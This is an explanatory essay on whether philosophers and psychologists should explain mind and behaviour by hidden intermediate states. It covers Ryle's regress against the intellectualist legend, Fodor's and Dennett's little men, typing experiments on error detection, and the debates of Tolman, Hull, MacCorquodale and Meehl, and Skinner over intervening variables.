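# Should philosophers explain mind and behaviour by hidden intermediate states?

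## What a hidden intermediate variable is, and what the dispute is about

People explain one another's behaviour by states that nobody can see. When a woman hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella to work, her neighbour explains that she took it because she believed it would rain. Psychologists do much the same when they place a drive, a mental map or a stored belief between what a creature encounters and what it does next. Philosophers have long argued over what such states are and whether their own theories of belief, knowledge and action should rest on them.

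Anyone in the kitchen could have observed the forecast and the umbrella. The word "believed" might only be shorthand for her tendency to carry umbrellas after such forecasts. It might name something inside her that the forecast caused and that later made her take the umbrella. Or it might connect this act to other things she would do and feel, such as leaving the washing indoors or being surprised by a blue sky at noon. In any case, the belief cannot have produced the act alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, a person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and does not want to get wet. The neighbour's explanation therefore depends on several unseen states, although it mentions only one.

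An *intermediate variable* is an unobserved quantity or state that a model places between observed causes and observed behaviour. As a diagram, the umbrella case has three parts:

observed cause (the forecast) → hidden state (the belief that it will rain) → observed behaviour (taking the umbrella)

"Hidden" means only that the state is not among the observations the model has to account for; a surgeon or an engineer might be able to observe it by other means. Some intermediate variables only summarise observed relations, while others are meant to name something real inside the organism. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) supplied the terms for this distinction.

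Most psychological models have more than one hidden state. In a *box-and-arrow model*, each box stands for a store or a process, and each arrow shows that one affects another. A model of the umbrella case might have a box for understanding speech, with an arrow to a store of beliefs. That store and a separate store of desires would both feed a planning process that ends in an arm movement. The fixed arrangement of such stores, processes and routes is a mind's *cognitive architecture*. A real example of a box-and-arrow model is the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the short-term holding of material while one uses it. It has components for speech sounds, for visual and spatial material, and for binding material into episodes.

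Weiskopf argues in *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* that psychologists define their components by what the components do, so one box in such a diagram may correspond to activity spread across the brain rather than to a single place. He says the model explains if researchers can manipulate its components, detect them by several independent techniques, and trace a wide range of phenomena to them. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replied under the post that a model without spatial detail is still a model of a mechanism, only a sketchier one. Another commenter added that the explanation would be in doubt if no part of the brain corresponded to a given box. Weiskopf answered that a correct account of the causes is explanatory whether or not anyone knows what underlies them: physicists treat water as a continuous medium to explain waves and as separate particles to explain diffusion.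 Both sides think a box must correspond to something that affects behaviour.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments about hidden states tend to mix three questions.

- Do hidden states exist? That is, does anything inside the creature match what the model describes?
- Does science need them in order to explain behaviour?
- Should philosophers state their account of belief or knowledge, of what it *is* to believe or know something, in terms of them?

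Whether an account of the mind posits hidden states, whether those states exist, and whether science should use them in explanations are separate questions. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–90) did not deny that things go on inside people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he objected that an explanation based on how a person represents her situation presupposes the very thing it ought to explain. He could therefore grant that inner states exist and still exclude them from the science. Eliminativists, such as the philosopher Paul Churchland, take "belief" to be a term in an everyday theory of how minds work. They expect neuroscience to show that the theory is false, much as chemists found that there is no phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists thought burning released. On their view, "belief" is meant to refer to a hidden state, but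 no such state exists.

For philosophers the most interesting combination is yes, yes and no, on which hidden states are real and science needs them, but the account of belief need not include them. Fragility shows how these answers can be consistent. A wine glass has a molecular structure, and a materials scientist needs that structure to explain why the glass shatters where a steel cup dents. But to be fragile is to break easily when struck, so a new ceramic with a quite different structure would be just as fragile if it broke as easily. Fragility is a *disposition*, a tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions, and one can say what it is without describing the molecular structure.

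The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reasons about belief in this way in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). Suppose that a man has, somewhere in memory, a stored item with the content that there is beer in the fridge. The item explains why he goes to the fridge when he wants a beer, why he tells a guest that there is some, and why an empty shelf would surprise him. Schwitzgebel can accept all of this and still hold that the man believes in virtue of the pattern of acting and reacting, whatever underlies it. He calls the position *superficialism*, though his "surface" takes in a good deal: the experiences a person is prone to have and the conclusions he is prone to draw, as well as his movements. (Schwitzgebel also doubts that memory holds such neat items. That is a separate bet, about what experiments will find.)

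Even if the dispute is about how to use the word "belief", the choice matters for theories of knowledge. A reader of *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* proposed two terms, "cognitive states of belief" for parts of the machinery and "attitudes of belief" for what people ascribe to one another. Schwitzgebel agreed that this was a choice of terms, and thought that practical reasons favoured his own use of "belief". A theory of knowledge that defines belief by the surface pattern depends much less on what experimenters find in the machinery than one that defines belief by the machinery itself.

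### Five positions

*Behaviourism* covers two programmes. In psychology, it is the attempt to explain behaviour by circumstances and history. For example, a hungry rat that has been given food for pressing a lever while a light is on later presses more often when the light comes on. In philosophy, it is the view that talk of minds is talk of behaviour and dispositions to it. One can hold either without the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes both from a rule of method, associated with the psychologist John Watson, that psychologists should study behaviour, not mental states.

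According to *functionalism*, what makes something a mental state of a certain kind is its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Similarly, a hard drive can be plastic or steel, and can use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as it does the right job in a computer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the job of a belief into what typically causes it (mostly evidence), what actions it causes, and how it interacts with other states in reasoning. Functionalism thus brings hidden states back into the account, but defines them by their role and leaves open what they are made of. *Materialism, Then and Now* (Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes an early theory of this sort, published in 1968 by the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, as granting behaviourists quite a lot while treating mental states as inner causes. Functionalists disagree about whether the description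 of a state's job should come from experiment or from common sense.

A *representation* is an internal state that carries content about something and that the system uses because of that content. *Representationalism about belief* is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content playing the right causal role. On this view, the woman with the umbrella has a representation of coming rain that she can use when she plans her day. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that it sits in her "belief box". Schwitzgebel opposes the view, but in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) he says it is probably the dominant one in recent academic philosophy.

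Schwitzgebel's own view, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, is *dispositionalism about belief*, which holds that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, whatever produces them. Unlike the behaviourists, he counts dispositions to feel and think as well as dispositions to behave. Someone in Moscow in 1937 might have privately condemned Stalin's purges without ever showing it in anything she did. She would still have had the belief, partly through what she said silently to herself.

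*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a woman who boards up her windows, makes some telephone calls and lays in food. We can't in practice use physics to predict what she will do next, but we can make sense of the whole pattern by supposing she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett calls this way of predicting "the intentional stance", and holds that to have beliefs is to behave in patterns that it captures. He accepts that a good enough chess machine would then have beliefs too. In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen sees a problem with this view, since beliefs of this kind seem to cause nothing. He argues that they are causes nevertheless, in the sense that intervening on them would change behaviour.

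| Position | Do hidden states exist? | Does science need them? | Should the account of belief be in terms of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism in psychology | Perhaps | No | No, where the question comes up |
| Behaviourism in philosophy | Leaves open | Leaves open | No |
| Functionalism (usual form) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by their causal roles |
| Representationalism | Yes | Yes | Yes, by their content and causal roles |
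| Dispositionalism | Leaves open | Leaves open | No |
| Interpretationism | Leaves open | Not for predicting from ascribed beliefs | No |

The labels overlap more than the table shows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and Dennett's interpretationism is also compatible with functionalism. One can even treat a dispositionalist as a functionalist who defines belief by its effects but not by its causes.

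### Four tests for any hidden state

Four tests help decide whether a particular explanation should include a particular hidden state, a question that general positions do not settle. The same tests apply to a rat, a person or a machine.

One question is whether the hidden state predicts anything new. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 9* (2016) reprints Skinner's verdict that an inner event which one only infers "adds nothing to a functional account", by which he meant an account of how behaviour varies with circumstances. He had a point, because if the only evidence of a man's thirst is that he drinks, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" only restates that he drinks. And if forecasts of rain always produced a belief that it would rain, and that belief always made people carry umbrellas, one could predict the umbrellas from the forecasts alone. The hidden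 state becomes useful when these connections are unreliable, or when many causes produce a single state that affects many kinds of behaviour. Someone who infers from the umbrella that the woman expects rain can predict that she will leave the washing indoors, and that telling her "that was yesterday's forecast" will change her mind about both. A behaviourist could add each of these regularities to the list afterwards, but the test is whether anyone used the hidden state to predict them beforehand.

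A successful prediction doesn't rule out a rival hidden state that would have predicted the same behaviour. The woman may carry an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry, or because she expects fierce sun and wants shade. This is *underdetermination*: the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. A few more observations would settle the umbrella case, but it is harder to decide between rival accounts of the form beliefs take. Beliefs might be something like stored sentences or something like a map, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way the difference could show. If you move a mountain on a map, its distance from everything else changes at once, whereas changing a sentence about the mountain leaves every other sentence as it was until somebody draws the inferences. People do hold inconsistent beliefs, which is easier to explain with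 sentences, although a theorist who allows several maps in one head can explain it too. If no evidence ever decides between two rivals, a representationalist can say that one is true and nobody knows which. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, accept that in some cases there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

Researchers can also ask whether they can alter the hidden state without changing the outward circumstances, and whether behaviour then changes. Placebo studies come close. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a design in which some smokers get cigarettes with nicotine and others get cigarettes without it. The experimenters tell half of each group that there is nicotine and the other half that there is none, so what the smokers believe varies separately from what they inhale. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 finding by Gu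 and colleagues that believing one was getting nicotine affected cravings, and one kind of learning from reward, more than actually getting it. That is good evidence against explaining the cravings by the chemical alone. It is weaker evidence for a hidden state, because the experimenters changed the belief by telling the smokers something, which is itself an observed cause. A behaviourist could redescribe the study as one about the effects of sentences. It would be harder to redescribe a study that changed the inner state directly. Such changes are difficult to make in a living brain and much easier in artificial systems such as *language models*, the AI systems trained to continue text on which chatbots run. The encyclopedia entry suggests that if these systems represent things in a complex enough way, they may count as believers on more theories than thermostats and chess computers did.

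A hidden state can do well on prediction, rivals and alteration and still be irrelevant to a philosophical question. One way to check is to imagine a being that behaves as we do but differs inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. If it is right to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever he has in his head, then belief does not depend on the human arrangement of stores and representations. A representationalist can reject that premise and say that Rudolfo only behaves like a believer. The inside plainly matters for other questions, such as why people cling to an opinion after seeing the evidence against it.

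Experiment could still partly settle the matter, even given this kind of reflection. In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism the day scientists could point to the very structure that a person has if she believes her daughter is at school. Six years later, in the comments on *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he was more guarded, saying that a perfect architectural theory would weaken his argument for defining belief by the surface but might not destroy it.

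## Tying a shoelace: does intelligent action need hidden planning?

Most adults can tie a shoelace while talking about something else, but few could say how they do it. One natural explanation is that they follow a plan too quickly to notice. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) argued that no such plan could be what makes an act intelligent, and he called the view he was attacking "the intellectualist legend".

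According to the legend, someone who acts intelligently always considers a rule or recipe first and then carries it out. The chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks, and the chess player runs through the relevant maxims before she moves. Ryle knew that defenders of this view might say the considering is very quick and may go unnoticed, so he argues against hidden planning as well as conscious planning.

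Ryle begins with counterexamples. A witty person can't cite the rules she uses to make jokes. People argued well before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning. A boy can pick up chess by watching which moves other players allow, without ever hearing a rule. These cases show that people often can't *state* the rules they observe, but someone who believes in unnoticed planning already accepts that. Ryle therefore needs a further argument, which he calls the crucial one.

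### The regress

The argument goes like this:

1. Whenever someone acts intelligently, what makes the act intelligent is an earlier inner act of considering how to do it.
2. Considering how to act is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid considering would not make the later act intelligent, so the considering must be intelligent too.
4. By step 1, there must then be a still earlier act of considering how to consider.
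5. The same goes for that act, and so on without end.

Nobody could finish an endless series of preparations before jumping into the sea. People do act intelligently, so at least one of the first three steps must be false.

To support step 2, Ryle imagines a hero about to swim out to a drowning man, and asks why a moral maxim comes to the hero's mind rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. Thinking of the recipe would be silly. Even the right maxim is general, so the hero still has to fit it to this man and this sea. Similarly, a soldier who accepts every strategic principle in Clausewitz is not yet a shrewd general.

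The regress depends on step 1. According to the legend, in Ryle's wording, a performance "of any sort" inherits "all its title to intelligence" from earlier planning. If only some intelligent acts need prior planning, the series can stop at one that doesn't. If planning supplies only part of an act's intelligence, the planning may itself be intelligent partly because of how the person does it, and again the series can stop. Ryle agrees that people often plan before they act and that shrewd planning is worth having, but he denies that they must always plan first.

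One can also resist step 2. Perhaps the right rule just comes to mind, through a process that nobody performs well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* leaves room for this by stating intellectualism as the view that an intelligent agent must have an internal state with propositional content, which can be true or false. Having a state is not an act, so no regress starts unless the agent must also use the state intelligently. But then something in the hero applies the right rule without any considering, and how the right rule gets applied was a large part of what the legend was supposed to explain.

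In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett defends Ryle against the charge of attacking a view nobody held. The legend may sound like such a view when stated so baldly, but Dennett thinks Ryle was after mistakes that few people avoid, even though everyone can scoff at them once somebody has pointed them out.

### One act, done in a certain way

Ryle's alternative starts from the difference between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Intelligent know-how takes more than good results. A clock keeps time and a drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we call neither intelligent. A skilled person is also ready to notice and correct slips, repeat what worked and learn from other people's examples. Her care is part of how she acts, not a separate act that comes first.

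Ryle's best-known example is a clown who trips on purpose. Ryle argues that the audience admires the tripping itself, as an exercise of a skill, rather than something else going on in the clown's head. A clumsy man might make the same movements without that skill. The skill is a disposition and not an event, hidden or visible, so a camera can't film it.

We tell skill from luck by looking at other things a person does or would do, without needing to look inside them. If a soldier hits the bull's eye, we look at his next shots, at whether he allows for a change in the wind, and at the advice he gives his neighbour. If a drunk makes a brilliant chess move, we look at the rest of his moves and ask whether he could explain this one.

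These dispositions are much broader than brittleness or a smoking habit. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch exercises that knowledge when she ties one, corrects her own mistakes, imagines the knot, teaches it, winces at a pupil's clumsy attempt, or works out from a bad knot where the pupil went wrong. A sailor boy may do most of this and still be unable to describe the knot in words. Ryle also distinguishes skill from habit. Drill teaches a recruit to repeat the same action "in his sleep", whereas a person trained in a skill, such as a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, is still learning as he acts.

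The account of belief is similar. A skater may tell everyone that the ice will hold, but he shows his doubts if he keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle. Modern dispositionalism developed from passages like this one.

An obvious complaint is that Ryle's explanations are thin. He compares them to saying that the glass broke when the stone hit it because it was brittle. That rules out some other explanations, such as the stone being unusually heavy, but it leaves out the structure that makes the glass brittle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out his reply. We already know that a wire conducts electricity, or that a man knows French, without having discovered any hidden process, and this knowledge entitles us to make predictions. Anyone who insists on a hidden mechanism to justify those predictions will also have to justify the inference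 to the mechanism.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks we can't know that the man speaks French until we have examined his brain, but it does little to help someone who wants to know how he manages to speak it. Similarly, a doctor might want to know why an injury has left a patient able to recognise a well-tied knot but unable to tie one. Saying that the patient has lost part of his know-how only describes the problem.

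Ryle says in his introduction that the book gives no new information about minds and aims to correct the way we relate the concepts we already use, so he wasn't trying to answer the doctor's question. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, notes that Ryle kept psychology for his last chapter and passed no judgment there on what the science's subject matter ought to be. The Stanford entry says that cognitive science was founded partly on the idea that intelligence involves unconscious computation. It holds that Ryle's objections apply to computations as much as to ghosts, if the computations are meant to be what our everyday mental words refer to. That condition matters because a computation could help to cause a clever act without being what anyone means by "clever".

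### Wittgenstein's warning

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose privately circulated notes Ryle had read, raised a related worry about an earlier step in our thinking. In section 308 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks how the philosophical problem about mental processes and behaviourism arises. He says it begins when we speak of processes and states and leave their nature open, expecting to learn more about them one day. Nobody notices this step, but it already commits us to a picture, because we have a definite idea of what it is to get to know a process better. When the picture fails us, we feel we must deny the unknown process, and we then seem to have denied that people think or remember, which Wittgenstein says he doesn't want to do.

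Place quotes an earlier example from Wittgenstein's *Blue Book* that makes the worry easier to see. A man whistling a tune breaks off in the middle, and he knows how to go on. What sort of process is this knowing? Wittgenstein suspects that we imagine something like a gramophone record inside the man, from which the tune plays, as if no tune could exist without one. There might be something of the sort in the man's brain, but his ability to finish the tune doesn't show it, and before anyone looked, we could already say that he knew how to go on.

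Wittgenstein adds in section 580 that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria, meaning that words for inner processes need public conditions for their use. This claim is weaker than behaviourism, since it neither equates pain with pain-behaviour nor denies that anything goes on inside people. It also differs from Skinner's objection to inferred inner causes. Place does group Wittgenstein with Ryle as a kind of behaviourist, because both trace the meaning of psychological words to public behaviour. He spells this kind of behaviourism with a "u" to distinguish it from the American programme, and grants that Wittgenstein did not accept the label.

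In *The Myth of the Quietist Wittgenstein*, Moyal-Sharrock (2017) takes the warning to be aimed at hidden processes that philosophers postulate in imitation of science, among which she includes present-day "internal representations". She also thinks philosophers should help scientists enter the laboratory with clear concepts. So a psychologist can comply with the warning by saying what process they mean and what would count as finding it. A written list of instructions would meet this requirement better than "unconscious planning", which fails it if no further detail is given.

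### The little man and his library

Fodor offered such a list in "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968). Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what a person does although she can't put it into words. Stich and Nichols think the paper may be the earliest philosophical account of explanations of this kind. Fodor wanted to keep inner causes without returning to a non-physical mind. In a book of the same year, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he argued that one need not be a behaviourist to avoid being a dualist.

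In his deliberately childish theory of shoe-tying, a little man lives in your head and keeps a library. When you intend to tie your shoes, he takes down a pamphlet called *Tying One's Shoes*. The first instruction tells him to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labelled with those words, which starts some machinery that makes your left hand take hold of the lace. He follows the remaining instructions in the same way, then puts the pamphlet back.

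Fodor's little man, who ties your shoes by following pamphlets, seems to repeat the mistake Ryle described, since he would need a smaller man to read the pamphlets for him. Fodor replies, in a passage that Pasanek (2011) reprints, that the explanation lies in the instructions, and that the little man only stands in for now for whatever psychological faculties apply them. Fodor admits that he knows of no correct theory of those faculties, and says that the little man makes this gap explicit.

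The regress stops if each step takes less intelligence than the task it helps explain. Suppose a theorist breaks tying a shoe into such steps, then does the same to any step that still needs some intelligence. If every round lowers the intelligence required by at least some fixed amount, she must eventually reach steps that need none and that a mechanism can do, such as closing the fingers when a signal arrives. Ryle's regress was endless because each inner act had to be intelligent in the same sense as the act it was supposed to explain.

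Dennett made the same move in *Brainstorms* (1978) with many little men. A theorist may begin with a clever one, as long as she then replaces him with a committee whose members are each more ignorant and narrow-minded. She does the same to each member until the only job left is something like answering yes or no when asked, which a machine can do. Dennett calls this "discharging" the little men. A theory that still has a clever one in it is unfinished, but it's easy to see which part still needs explaining.

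Decomposition stops the regress by giving up step 1. The simplest steps are not intelligent and get no intelligence from earlier planning. The skill as a whole comes from the way they fit together. Ryle should be able to accept this as a claim about causes. Fodor also accepts much of what Ryle said about care and style. In another extract in Pasanek (2011), he says that the library has pamphlets on speaking Latin and on typing "Afghanistan", but none on being intelligent or on speaking Latin fluently. Someone who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only better. If speaking it well needed separate instructions, Fodor says, so would following those instructions well, and Ryle's regress would return.

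Ryle's questions about the hero are harder to answer, such as who chooses the pamphlet. With a shoelace the choice is easy, because the intention to tie one's shoes matches the title. A man on a beach who sees someone drowning has no title to go by. The instruction "take the left end" also leaves out how to find the end of a wet lace in the dark. Fodor can say that choosing and adjusting are further jobs to break into steps, and the regress argument doesn't show that this is impossible. But his proposal remains unproven until someone does this for each task and finds evidence that people actually work that way, since a list of steps that would tie a shoe may not be the one that anyone's nervous system goes through.

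### What the typists' fingers registered

Typing is a good source of such evidence because a computer can time every keystroke and change what the typist sees. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump did both in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). Skilled typists copied words that appeared one at a time, and their typing appeared on the screen. Without the typists' knowledge, the program sometimes put an error into a word they had typed correctly and sometimes corrected an error they had made. The experimenters then compared what the typists said about their own accuracy with the timing of their keystrokes, since typists usually slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key.

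The typists based their reports on what the screen showed, taking the blame for errors the program had inserted and the credit for its corrections. But their fingers slowed after real errors, including those the program had corrected, and did not slow after inserted ones. In a second experiment the typists judged each word as soon as they had typed it, and the pattern was the same. In a third, the experimenters warned the typists that the program might interfere. The typists became fairly good at spotting inserted errors but still tended to take credit for corrections, and their timing still depended on the keys they had pressed.

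Logan and Crump concluded that there are two inner checks, one sensitive to the screen and the other to the keystrokes. If a single check had produced both the report and the slowing, the two should have agreed. Science News' *The fingers don't lie* reports Logan's suggestion that the checks form a hierarchy, in which a lower system does the work and a higher one assigns credit and blame. Jonathan Cohen, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told the magazine that the experiments were a clever way to separate such systems.

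This is evidence that the skill has layers, which reflection on the word "skilful" would never have uncovered. It is less direct than it may look, because the experimenters altered the screen, which is an outward circumstance. A determined behaviourist could say that the typists had two responses, one to what they saw and one to what they felt at the keys. But a keystroke is an error only relative to what the typist was trying to type, so he would have to add that the second response depends on a comparison with the correct word, and that comparison is a hidden check. The results are much weaker evidence about what form the check takes, and they don't show that the lower system consults instructions, as Fodor's little man does.

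Ryle could also say that fast copy-typing is mostly drill, and that he was writing about something else. I don't think he should rely on this reply, since noticing one's slips is one of his own marks of skill. Typists detect their slips in two ways at once, and the result of one can conflict with what they sincerely say about their performance. His description of the skilled person as "ready to detect and correct lapses" therefore covers at least two abilities, and he gave no reason to expect their results to differ.

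His point about concepts is easier to defend. Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, distinguish what thinking is from what has to happen in a creature for it to be able to think, and they assign only the second question to cognitive science. On that division, Logan and Crump learned something about what makes skilled typing possible. They identified their skilled typists in the ordinary way, by how well they typed, and would have had to do so whatever the keystroke times had shown. Logan's remark to Science News that "the fingers knew the truth" is vivid but not literally true. The typist knew how to type, and part of what enabled her to do it was a check whose result she could not report.

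## Rats in mazes: how intermediate variables entered psychology

Logan and Crump could compare what their typists did with what the typists said about it. Psychologists who study rats have only the behaviour, and in the 1930s they argued over how much they could infer from it. Much of the argument concerned an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930 at the University of California.

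Their maze had fourteen T-shaped junctions in a row. At each junction, one arm led onward and the other was a dead end, and entering the dead end counted as an error. All the rats were hungry. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, and the second group never did. The third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

The first group's errors fell steadily, while the second group kept making many. The third group first found food at the end of its run on day 11, so the food could not affect its errors until day 12, when they dropped sharply. Ormrod (2008) points out that once these rats had food, they did as well as the group that had been getting it all along, and then did better.

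According to the stimulus–response theories of the time, a reward gradually strengthens the response just before it. If so, the third group should have improved slowly from day 11, as the first group had from day 1. A rat could hardly have learned fourteen turns from a single meal. The rats had apparently learned the maze in the first ten days without showing it, because they had no reason to hurry to the end. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, addressed to the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, Tolman argued that conditioning would never explain it, because the rats learn before they are making the correct responses to any great extent.

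The experiment does not settle whether learning needs a reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists the claim that it settles the question "unequivocally" among their persistent errors. Ormrod notes that the unrewarded rats also improved somewhat, so something may have been rewarding them, perhaps just getting out of the maze. Even if they were being rewarded, the third group had learned more by day 11 than its errors showed. This difference is the evidence for a hidden state, but we can infer little from it about the state's form. The caption in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* gives Tolman's view that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze, but a memory of which arms were dead ends would have served them just as well.

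Guthrie objected instead that Tolman needed another principle to get from the rat's expectation to any movement. He was right, because the rat, like the woman with the umbrella, needs a desire as well as an expectation.

### Putting a variable in the middle

Tolman proposed a general scheme for intermediate states in 1938. According to UTEP's course notes *Edward Tolman*, he paired each outward condition at a choice point in a maze with an inner variable. For example, he paired the time since the rat last ate with its *demand* for food. He reasoned that behaviour depends on so many conditions that nobody could test every combination, so a theorist should break the problem into parts. A former student quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning* remembered him telling a class that S-R theory needed an O, for "organism", in the middle and a B, for "behavior", at the end, and then calling it the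 "SOB" theory.

His rival Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted psychology to be as exact as physics. Hull's central variable was *habit strength*, which he defined in 1943 by an equation:

H = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t is the delay before it arrives, t′ is the time between the stimulus and the response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. The other letters, apart from e, are constants that the experimenter estimates from data. Habit strength rises with each rewarded trial, but by less each time, and longer delays reduce it. The experimenter can set every variable on the right of the equation with a clock, a scale or a tally.

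The American psychologist Neal Miller argued for such variables in 1959, using thirst as his example. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by keeping water from it, feeding it dry food, or injecting it with salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine it takes to stop the rat drinking. A theorist who links each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects needs 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all the causes act on a single variable, thirst, which produces all the effects, the theorist needs only 3 + 3 = 6.

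The saving grows quickly, since ten causes and ten effects need 100 direct links but only 20 through one intermediate variable. Two of each need four links either way, and with one of each the extra variable adds a link. Skinner's complaint about explaining a man's drinking by his thirst applies to this last case.

The six-link model also rules out some results that the nine-link model allows. Suppose a salt injection and a day without water make rats press the bar equally fast. If both act only through thirst, and bar-pressing rises steadily with thirst, the two groups must be equally thirsty, so they should also drink the same amount and tolerate the same bitterness. In the nine-link model, the groups might differ on these measures. Philosophers later turned this difference between the models into a statistical test.

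### The distinction of 1948

Tolman and Hull both used the phrase "intervening variable" without making clear whether they were describing something inside the rat. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought they were using it for two different things. They proposed that psychologists keep the phrase for a variable that meets three conditions:

- Its definition contains no words that one cannot reduce to the observed relations.
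- The truth of those relations is both necessary and sufficient for the truth of statements about the variable.
- One can calculate its value just by grouping terms in the equations that fit the observations.

Habit strength, as Hull's equation defines it, meets all three. If the equation fits the data, habit strength exists in the only sense the definition allows, so it would make no sense to accept the data and reject the variable. Hull's way of grouping the terms has no special status. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent sets of variables that would result from multiplying out the factors differently, and the only reason to prefer one set to another is convenience.

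A *hypothetical construct* is a variable that fails these conditions because it refers to something that nobody has observed. If it is real, the observed relations must hold, but they could all hold without it. Their example, also from Hull, is the "fractional anticipatory goal response". Hull supposed that a rat on its way through a maze already makes small parts of the eating response, and that the sensations from these movements help to steer it. His construct could be false even if the rats behaved exactly as he predicted, because they might do so for some other reason.

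MacCorquodale and Meehl allowed both kinds of variable in science but held hypothetical constructs to a stricter standard. A construct should fit the findings of neighbouring sciences, which for psychology means findings about the nervous system. They thought psychoanalysts often broke this rule without noticing. A psychoanalyst may first use "libido" as a name for a person's sexual needs, then a few pages later describe it as flowing, getting dammed up and turning into anxiety, although the brain has no channels that could carry it.

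Even a pure intervening variable can rest on an assumption that might be false. One can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it moves a needle, and the two methods agree as a matter of fact, not by definition. Similarly, anyone who measures thirst by both bar-pressing and drinking assumes that the two measures will agree, even if she claims nothing about what happens inside the rat.

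### What Tolman meant

MacCorquodale and Meehl took Tolman's variables to be summaries, although they noticed that he had illustrated them with one of Hull's diagrams, which contained hypothetical constructs. Amundson (1983), in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, argues that behaviourists and their opponents have both misread Tolman in this way. On the usual account, Tolman used intervening variables to talk about purposes and expectations without claiming that such things existed in the rat. Amundson examined Tolman's philosophical background and his writings on method, and concluded that Tolman was a realist. Amundson thinks the misreading has led people to underestimate Tolman's influence on modern cognitive psychology.

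Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues instead that the map was a metaphor in a quarrel among behaviourists over how much psychology should borrow from physiology. In 1959 Tolman called his concepts "merely an aid to thinking" and said that people really see only the conditions and the behaviour. He also hardly mentioned cognitive maps after his famous 1948 article on them, which would be odd if he thought he had discovered them.

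Both could be partly right, since the 1959 remark came late in a long career. *Ambivalent Tolman* argues that it is anachronistic to read the early Tolman as a cognitive psychologist, but quotes passages in which he writes of animals "representing" the results of their acts. The rats' behaviour is better evidence than Tolman's opinion of it, and Delmore's point about that behaviour is more damaging.

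In the "sunburst" experiment of 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then replaced it with many straight paths fanning out from the start. Some rats chose the one that led towards the food. A lamp stood near the food in both training and testing, so the rats could have simply headed for the light, though psychologists have often treated the result as proof that they had a mental map. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis from 2026, reports that the lamp was behind the reward and was the only light in the room, that the result replicates poorly, and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. The latent-learning result doesn't depend on a light, so the case for a hidden memory in rats is much stronger than the case for a map.

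### Skinner's shortcut

Skinner had been studying some of the same conditions as Tolman. In a passage reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he recalls that he called them "third variables", in addition to the stimulus and the response, while Tolman called them "intervening". He thought this might have been where his kind of psychology split from what became cognitive psychology. The number of hours a rat has gone without food is a fact about its history, and an experimenter can record it without assuming anything between the stimulus and the response.

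Skinner's main argument, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), concerns a chain of three links in which someone withholds water from an animal, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If withholding water reliably produces thirst and thirst reliably produces drinking, then withholding water reliably produces drinking, and a psychologist can study that relation directly. If either connection is unreliable, knowing about thirst will not improve the prediction from the first link. To change the animal's behaviour, the psychologist has to change its circumstances anyway. So Skinner thought psychologists could skip the middle link, even if it existed.

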